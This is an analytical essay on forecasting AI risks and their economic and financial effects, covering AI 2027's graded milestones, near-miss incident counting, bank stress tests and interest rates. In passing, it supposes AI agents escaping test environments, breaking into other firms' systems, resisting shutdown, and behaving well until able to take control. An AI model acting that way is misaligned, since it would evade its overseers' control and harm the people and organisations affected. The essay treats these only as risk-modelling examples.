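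They mainly recommend using such forecasts to decide which futures to prepare for, rather than planning around a single date. They suggest writing down in advance what would trigger a change of plan, such as AI systems completing software projects that take several weeks, or automating more than half of AI research. Detecting the second trigger requires data that AI companies might not want to publish.

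*AI 2027*, which the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, contains unusually many dated milestones for a catastrophe scenario. It describes AI progress month by month, up to systems that can take control from humans. In early 2026 its authors graded the forecasts for 2025 and estimated that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. The scenario has AI overtaking the best human programmers in March 2027, 23 months after publication. At 65% of the pace, that would take 35 months and happen in early 2028. This conversion is rough because AI speeds up its own development in the scenario, so later milestones may not be delayed in the same proportion as early ones.

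This kind of grading is valuable even though the authors did it themselves, because readers can check the markers. It tests the speed of progress. *AI 2027* has two endings, one in which AI kills nearly everyone and one in which people keep control, and they share the same story until late 2027. Every marker before then is equally likely under both endings, so even a perfect score on those markers would not change the odds between them.

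### Can near misses fill the gap?

An industry with few disasters can still learn from events that might have become disasters. American nuclear regulators estimate, for each serious reactor incident, the chance that it would have led to core damage. Adding up these chances over a year gives an expected number of accidents, even if none happened:

expected catastrophes = Σ P(catastrophe | incident i)

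The same method works less well for the AI incidents of 2026, because incidents that stopped early provide little evidence about the chance that an incident becomes a catastrophe. Suppose that six times in a year, an AI agent leaves its test environment and breaks into another company's computers but does little damage. The expected number of catastrophes that year is 0.0006 if each incident had a 1-in-10,000 chance of becoming one, and 0.06 if each had a 1-in-100 chance. Six incidents are also consistent with an underlying rate of anywhere from about 2 to 13 a year, but that uncertainty matters far less than the uncertainty about escalation.

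Reactor engineers can estimate that chance because they know which safeguards remained and how often each fails. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) explain in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that classical risk assessment assumes analysts can list most of the ways a system might fail, whereas general-purpose AI operates in open-ended settings and can fail in ways that hide the error. An analyst might know that an agent got past one barrier without knowing how many were left.

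Changes in reporting also distort the count. Some governments now require companies to report serious incidents. If that raised the share of incidents that become public from 20% to 60%, the reported count would triple even if the actual number of incidents stayed the same. The number of AI agents in use may also be growing quickly, so the count could rise even if the rate per agent fell.

Incidents are much better evidence about the early steps of a risk model than about the later ones. If a company had put the chance of an agent escaping its test environment at 1 in 1,000 a year and it happened within months, the estimate would look far too low, as NASA's 1 in 100,000 did after Challenger. But such incidents can't show whether the later steps, in which the agent resists being shut down and causes large-scale harm, are likely or nearly impossible. They also wouldn't reveal a system that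 behaves well until it can take control.

### Do the numbers mislead?

In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) argue that governments depend too heavily on ranking AI risks by likelihood, because experts disagree too much and any single scenario is unlikely to happen as written. They also point out that Britain's security risk assessment leaves out emerging risks more than two years ahead, and those with a yearly likelihood below 1 in 100,000. An uncertain estimate can therefore exclude a risk from planning.

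They would supplement these rankings by collecting varied scenarios and asking which government powers would help in each, such as shutting down an AI system or coordinating with other countries. In a pilot, the researchers rated 13 of 65 such powers themselves. Coordination within and between governments ranked near the top under most of the rules they tried. When they counted only powers that could decide the outcome, the ability to contain a deployed AI system ranked first. The ranking means little with so few ratings, but the method shows who would have to act.

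Counting the scenarios in which a power helps doesn't remove the need for probabilities, though, because it gives every scenario the same weight. Suppose one power helps in six scenarios that each have a 0.1% chance, and another helps in two that each have a 1% chance. The first has the higher count, but the second is more than three times as likely to be needed. The choice of scenarios matters just as much. Mengesha and colleagues note that 12 of the 15 scenarios in an earlier American planning exercise were about terrorism, which skewed the resulting list of priorities.

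This supports the usual reply to critics of numerical risk estimates, that decisions depend on probabilities whether or not anyone writes them down. A company that releases an AI system, for example, has judged the risk acceptable. Murray and colleagues make the related point that published figures let experts find the exact step on which they disagree.

A written number can still do harm if it looks more reliable than it is. The European Union's code of practice for AI asks companies to use "state of the art" methods to model risk, but Jackson and colleagues, drawing on a workshop with 22 experts, report no agreement on what those are. The unsolved problems they list include how to validate a model and who should build it. Until these are solved, a company could choose whichever method puts its estimate under a regulator's limit. If the limit were $100 million in added yearly harm, for example,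 human experts might estimate $600 million and a language model $60 million. The largest gap in the ransomware study was at least that large.

A cautious regulator also cannot treat the total as an upper or lower limit, because it contains errors in both directions and nobody knows which are larger. Murray and colleagues leave out unknown routes to success and the most extreme losses, which biases their estimates downward. They also assume that criminals have full access to the AI and that defenders don't improve their methods, which biases the estimates upward.

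One partial solution is to place each risk in a broad probability band, as in a method for AI risks by Wisakanto and colleagues that both Murray's and Jackson's teams discuss. Bands avoid false precision, but a small revision can still move a risk near a boundary into a different band.

A stricter rule would require anyone who publishes a risk model to include predictions about common events, such as the number of ransomware attacks per group next year. If those predictions were inaccurate, regulators would have a reason to reject the model long before a catastrophe tested it, though accurate predictions wouldn't validate the model's estimate for a catastrophe, which depends on other steps.

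## Economic and financial knock-on effects of AI shocks

Murray and colleagues' ransomware model counts the costs of attacks to their victims, but not the losses to the banks that lent to those victims or to the workers and customers who depend on them. Central banks have begun to look at these wider effects. When the Federal Reserve surveyed its contacts for its November 2026 report on financial stability, 87% named AI as a major risk, according to CNA's *Fed's Barr warns on AI risks to financial system*. This figure is the share of contacts who worry about AI, not the probability of a crisis. Their concerns varied, and included cyberattacks, complicated financing and a slowdown in AI earnings that could pull down the stock market.

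### Three different shocks

An AI system could fail, or someone could use one in an attack. Investors could decide that AI companies are worth much less than they paid for them. Or AI could work so well that it takes business from existing firms and jobs from their workers. Each shock would reach the rest of the economy by a different route:

| Shock | Banks and credit | Jobs | Public finances |
|---|---|---|---|
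| AI failure or attack | Payments stop, depositors withdraw money | Work stops until systems recover | Emergency support and repairs |
| Collapse in AI investments | Losses on shares, bonds and data-center loans | Less construction, less spending by shareholders | Lower taxes on profits and capital gains |
| Rapid AI success | Displaced firms and workers default, others repay more easily | Some occupations shrink quickly | Less tax from wages, more from profits, higher benefits |

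A failure or attack spreads furthest when many firms depend on the same supplier. Weistroffer (2026) studied this problem for the European Central Bank (ECB) in *Financial stability implications of AI adoption in the financial industry and the real economy*. Banks and asset managers can share a risk even when they use AI for different tasks, because they rely on the same few model and cloud companies (EconoTimes, *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability*, 2026).

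Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor, warned in November that trading models could converge on the same trades, and that AI agents acting for depositors could speed up bank runs. Runs are already fast; in March 2023, depositors tried to withdraw $42 billion from Silicon Valley Bank in one day.

A collapse in AI investments would hurt shareholders first. If American households lost $10 trillion on shares and spent 3 cents less for every dollar lost, spending would fall by $300 billion, or about 1% of the country's output. Debt would spread the losses to lenders. Portfolio's *Figyelmeztet az EKB* (2026) describes the ECB's concern that AI companies are borrowing for long periods to buy hardware that soon becomes outdated. If a company repays a ten-year loan in equal installments but the chips securing it are worthless after five years, the lender is still owed half the loan and has no collateral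 left.

Some of the demand for AI products is also circular. Bentzien reports in *Vujcic* that Boris Vujčić, the ECB's vice-president, gave the example of chipmakers and cloud companies that invest in AI labs in return for promises to buy their products. If a chipmaker invests $10 billion in a lab that spends it all on chips, the chipmaker records $10 billion of sales without any money from outside customers. If the lab fails, the chipmaker loses its investment and a customer.

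Rapid success with AI would both help and strain public finances. Suppose output is 100, with wages of 60 taxed at 30% and profits of 40 taxed at 15%, so the government collects 24. If AI raised output to 125, tax revenue would fall only if the wage share dropped from 60% to below 28%. But the extra output could take decades to come, while displaced workers would need support immediately.

These shocks can also trigger one another. *AI-modellerna hotar finansiell stabilitet* (Colliander, 2026) reports that Andrew Bailey, who heads the Bank of England and chairs the international Financial Stability Board, warned the G20's finance ministers in August that advanced AI models raise the risk of cyberattacks and could amplify a fall in markets. Markets could crash even if AI satisfies its users and becomes cheaper for them. The Brussels Times' *Eurozone faces dual threat of sovereign debt shifts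 and AI market turmoil* (2026) reports the ECB's view that cheaper rival models could undermine the earnings investors expect.

Protection against one shock can increase exposure to another. A bank that sells its AI bonds and lends the money to call centers will lose less if AI disappoints but more if AI succeeds.

### Economists' forecasts of growth and employment

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) collected forecasts of AI's effects on the American economy from 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and policy organizations, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. The survey took eight hours on average. About 3% of the experts the researchers contacted completed it, and only two of the economists came from the group they had invited as especially well known. Reweighting the economists by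 experience and region made little difference to the results.

Participants considered three levels of AI ability by the end of 2030. An ability counted only if AI was as cheap and reliable as people are today.

- **Slow:** AI can do half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day.
- **Moderate:** It can do almost all software jobs that take five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere people can.
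- **Rapid:** It surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks, shortens years of research to months or days, and runs robots that can help in any home or factory.

The economists gave these scenarios average probabilities of 39%, 47% and 14%. The superforecasters gave rapid progress 13%, and the public gave it 18%. As in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 survey, respondents predicted which scenario experts would choose, so these aren't exactly the probabilities of the scenarios themselves.

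The table shows the median forecasts for mid-century. "Overall" means the forecaster did not assume any particular scenario. The participation rate, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one, was 62.6% in January 2025.

| | Economists | AI experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly growth 2045–49, overall | 2.5% | 3.0% | 2.5% | 2.8% |
| Yearly growth 2045–49, rapid progress | 3.5% | 5.3% | 4.0% | 4.5% |
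| Typical 80% range for growth, rapid progress | 1.0–7.0% | 2.3–9.3% | 1.0–7.0% | 2.5–7.1% |
| Participation in 2050, overall | 58.3% | 60% | 58.2% | 60% |
| Participation in 2050, rapid progress | 55.0% | 54% | 54.6% | 57.7% |

For 2025–29, the economists expected growth of 2.5% a year overall and 3.3% if AI progressed rapidly. The overall figure is higher than eight of nine government and private forecasts, but still modest for a group that gave moderate or rapid progress a 61% chance. The economists most often explained this by saying that new technologies spread slowly, as electricity and personal computers did. They also mentioned an aging population, trade wars and shortages of energy and chips.

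The economists' forecasts imply that the economy would be 25% larger by 2050 with rapid AI progress than in their overall forecast, because small differences in growth add up over time.

Karger and colleagues estimated how many jobs AI would displace by comparing the economists' forecasts of labor force participation in 2050 under rapid AI progress (55.0%) and slow progress (59.2%). Multiplying the 4.2-percentage-point gap by about 270 million adults gives about 11 million people, which they rounded to 10 million. They caution that the rapid and slow worlds could differ in ways other than AI.

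The economists' rapid scenario has been described as a large change with historical parallels. That description is reasonable for growth, which averaged about 4% a year from 1951 to 1973. It is less convincing for employment, because labor force participation has never been below 58% in official monthly figures, which begin in 1948.

The medians also don't show how uncertain the economists were. When Karger and colleagues combined the economists' individual distributions, they got about a one-in-seven chance that labor force participation would be below 45% in 2050 if AI progress was rapid. That would mean tens of millions of people had left the workforce.

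### What forecasters disagree about

People can disagree about growth because they expect different AI developments or because they expect the same developments to have different economic effects. An overall growth forecast reflects both judgments, since it weights the growth expected in each AI scenario by that scenario's probability.

Treating the economists' medians as averages gives a rough idea of how much the probability of rapid progress and the growth forecast for that scenario each matter. Doubling the economists' probability from 14% to 28% would raise expected growth in the late 2040s by about 0.16 percentage points. Keeping the probability at 14% but replacing their 3.5% growth forecast with the AI experts' 5.3% would raise it by 0.25 points.

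Karger and colleagues divided the variation in the forecasts in a similar way and found that disagreement about long-run outcomes came mainly from different beliefs about the effects of capable AI. The economist Tom Cunningham had instead argued that people mostly agree on the economics and disagree about how capable AI will become. Disagreement within each group was also larger than the differences between groups.

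The finding depends on what counts as an effect. The scenarios describe what AI can do in 2030, not how widely people use it, so a disagreement about adoption counts as one about effects. They also don't cover progress after 2030. Two economists who both assume slow progress until then may expect very different AI in 2045, and that also counts as a disagreement about effects. The result is therefore weaker evidence against Cunningham for 2050 than for 2030.

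Published estimates vary at least as much. In March 2026, an ECB speaker noted the "extraordinary dispersion" of estimates of AI's economic impact. In studies that Karger and colleagues review, Daron Acemoglu expects AI to add about 0.07 percentage points a year to near-term productivity growth. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu put the odds of explosive growth by 2100 at roughly 50% if developers build AI that can broadly replace human labor.

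### Stress tests and the Bank of England

Regulators use stress tests to examine whether banks could survive an AI crash, which growth forecasts don't show. These tests fix a severe scenario and calculate the losses it would cause. Suppose a bank has €100 billion of risk-adjusted loans and €15 billion of capital, and must keep at least €8 billion of that capital. If the scenario costs it €5 billion, it has €10 billion left and passes. It would pass whether the scenario had a 10% or a 0.1% chance of happening, so the result doesn't show how much to spend on preventing a crisis.

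Testing each bank separately can miss losses that firms cause one another. Suppose investment funds hold €50 billion of AI companies' bonds, and worried customers withdraw money. The funds sell €10 billion of bonds, which lowers the price by 5%, so they lose €2 billion on the €40 billion they keep. That loss may prompt more withdrawals.

The Bank of England's system-wide exploratory scenario is meant to capture such reactions. The current exercise, only the second so far, examines how a severe global downturn would spread through private markets to asset managers, investors and banks, and is due to finish in 2027. Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026), a Bloomberg report from October, reports that the downturn starts with a "severe but plausible" supply and geopolitical shock. AI valuations fall in the scenario, and AI development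 slows.

The exercise therefore includes a collapse in AI investments, but only as part of a wider recession, which makes it hard to separate the damage from AI. A scenario in which AI development slows also can't test the effects of rapid success. According to an unnamed source in the same report, officials are discussing turmoil caused by AI as an option for the next exercise. Other sources said the Bank had not decided anything and had other options.

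Officials also worry about cyberattacks and about AI trading agents that all react to a shock in the same way. Both are hard to include in a stress test. Banks have records of how borrowers behaved in past recessions, but no comparable record of a market crash in which thousands of AI agents were trading.

### The ECB's map of exposures

The ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (November 2026) considers all three shocks without committing to a single scenario. The ECB warns that share prices depend on very ambitious earnings expectations, that AI companies are taking on more debt, and that circular financing makes real demand hard to judge. It doesn't think a fall in AI asset prices would directly cause large losses at euro area banks, but it notes their strong links to investment funds and other lenders that could suffer more.

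Euro area banks have little direct exposure to the AI supply chain. By June, they had committed €24.3 billion to 165 large companies in it and their subsidiaries, according to UA.News' *ECB warns of AI borrowing and public debt risks in euro area*. Losing the entire sum would cost the banks about 2% of their core capital, which is well over €1 trillion. But the borrowers had not yet used €11 billion of the commitment. Companies tend to draw on such credit when other lenders refuse them, so the banks' actual lending could rise by more than 80% just as the loans became riskier.

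Weistroffer's study looks at firms that could gain or lose from other companies' use of AI. According to Portfolio, researchers had a language model assess 100,000 firms and used the results to train a second model, which scored about 4.5 million firms from their business descriptions. Each firm was scored separately on how much AI could help it and on how much AI could threaten its sales, prices or place in the market. About 20% of firms had above-average benefits and below-average risks, 19% were above average on both, and 60% were below average on both. Fewer than 0.5% had above-average risks without above-average benefits.

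That last figure doesn't mean that few firms will lose. Nearly every firm with a high risk score also had a high benefit score, and scores that a model generates from one short description may partly reflect how relevant AI seems to the business. The categories are also relative to the average, so they would not change if every firm's risk doubled.

The ECB describes several ways that trouble at these firms could spread to the financial system. Weaker firms could default on loans, investment funds could lose money on the firms' shares, and workers who lost income could fall behind on mortgages. Losses might appear first in funds, which own many shares in the companies most affected by AI. But the researchers did not estimate actual productivity gains or the probability that any firm would fail. They also left out some industries, and their percentages don't account for firm size. A regulator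 can use the scores to decide where to look first, but can't calculate an expected loss from them.

### Interest rates as a forecast

Financial market prices are another kind of forecast, because investors lose money when they are wrong. In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and real interest rates*, Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish argue that real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates should rise if people expect AI either to make them much richer or to kill them. People have less reason to save if they expect to be rich later or don't expect to live to spend the money. When they save less and want to borrow more, interest rates rise.

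The usual formula for this is

r ≈ ρ + ηg + δ

Here r is the real interest rate, ρ is people's impatience, g is the growth of consumption and δ is the yearly chance of extinction. As in Weitzman's dismal theorem, η measures how quickly the value of extra money to people falls as they get richer. With ρ at 1% and η at 1, ordinary growth of 2% gives a real rate of 3%. Growth of 10% gives 11%, and so does 2% growth with an 8% yearly chance of extinction.

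Share prices are harder to interpret because faster growth raises future profits, but higher interest rates reduce their present value. In a simple model these effects cancel out when η is 1, and share prices fall when η is higher. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish also found that real rates have tended to be higher when people expected faster growth. In 2023 they concluded that markets did not expect transformative AI within the next 30 years.

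Long-term government bond yields have since reached their highest in two decades, according to Xinhua's *ECB warns of looming risks from AI valuations, sovereigns, geopolitics* (2026). These are nominal yields, which include expected inflation, and the ECB attributes the rise to higher inflation and worries about public debt. Heavy borrowing to build data centers can also push up real rates, even if nobody expects AI to transform the economy. The rise is therefore not good evidence that investors expect AI to cause either economic transformation or extinction.

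Yields are also far below 11%. Ten-year American yields were last above 6% in 2000, so a two-decade high is presumably below that. Real rates are lower still when people expect inflation. Investors clearly don't treat explosive growth or extinction as nearly certain in the next few years.

Interest rates are much less informative about smaller probabilities. A bond payment is worth nothing to a dead investor and very little to an extremely rich one. If either outcome has a probability p of happening before a bond pays out in T years, it lowers the bond's value by at most a share p. Spread over the bond's life, that raises the yearly interest rate by at most −ln(1 − p)/T:

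| Chance of extinction or extreme wealth before the bond pays out | Largest rise in the 10-year real rate | Largest rise in the 30-year real rate |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0.3 points | 0.1 points |
| 20% | 2.2 points | 0.7 points |
| 50% | 6.9 points | 2.3 points |

A 20% chance of extinction within 30 years would add only about 0.7 percentage points to the 30-year rate, which changes in inflation or government borrowing could easily hide. The worried group in the Forecasting Research Institute's project gave 20% for the whole period to 2100, which implies an even smaller effect. Rates would also move little if investors shared the economists' view in Karger and colleagues' survey. With η at 1, a 14% chance of rapid progress that adds one point to growth would raise rates by about 0.14 points. Low real rates are evidence against confident predictions of imminent transformation, but they can't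 be used to tell a 3% risk of extinction from a 0.4% one.

Another objection is that investors can't hedge against an event that no one survives. A trader who expects extinction can bet that interest rates will rise, but the bet pays off only if other investors become worried while there is still time to spend the winnings. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish reply that someone who expects the world to end can borrow now, spend the money and never repay it. Such borrowing puts some upward pressure on rates, but lenders limit how much each person can borrow, and anyone who turns out to be wrong must repay the loan. A worried minority may therefore have little effect on rates, even if it is right.

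The argument also depends on savers sharing in the growth. If workers expect AI to take their jobs, they may save more, which pushes interest rates down. Owners of AI companies might meanwhile expect to get much richer, and a single interest rate can't show both expectations.

### What could be checked by 2030

Karger and colleagues' short-term forecasts will be the easiest to score. Official statistics on average growth for 2025–29 and the participation rate will be available by early 2030. But the economists' combined 80% range for growth runs from 0.7% to 4.6%, so one outcome will be weak evidence of whether their 2.5% forecast was better than the official forecasts of around 2%. Participation is usually steadier, so it may be more informative. The economists expected a rate of 61.5% in 2030 with slow progress and 59.3% with rapid progress.

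At most one of the three sets of conditional forecasts can be scored. If progress is slow, the forecasts for rapid progress, which matter most for planning, will remain untested.

Researchers could also follow the 4.5 million firms in Weistroffer's study to see whether those with high risk scores lost more sales or defaulted more often than similar firms with low scores. That would test the ranking, but the study gives no default probabilities to check. Regulators can compare the losses in the Bank of England's exercise with banks' actual losses only if AI shares crash before 2030. Insurers made a similar comparison between hurricane models and actual losses after Hurricane Andrew.

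If AI progress is rapid, researchers could partially test the interest-rate argument by checking whether real rates rose before growth did. This would show how much warning the bond market gave.
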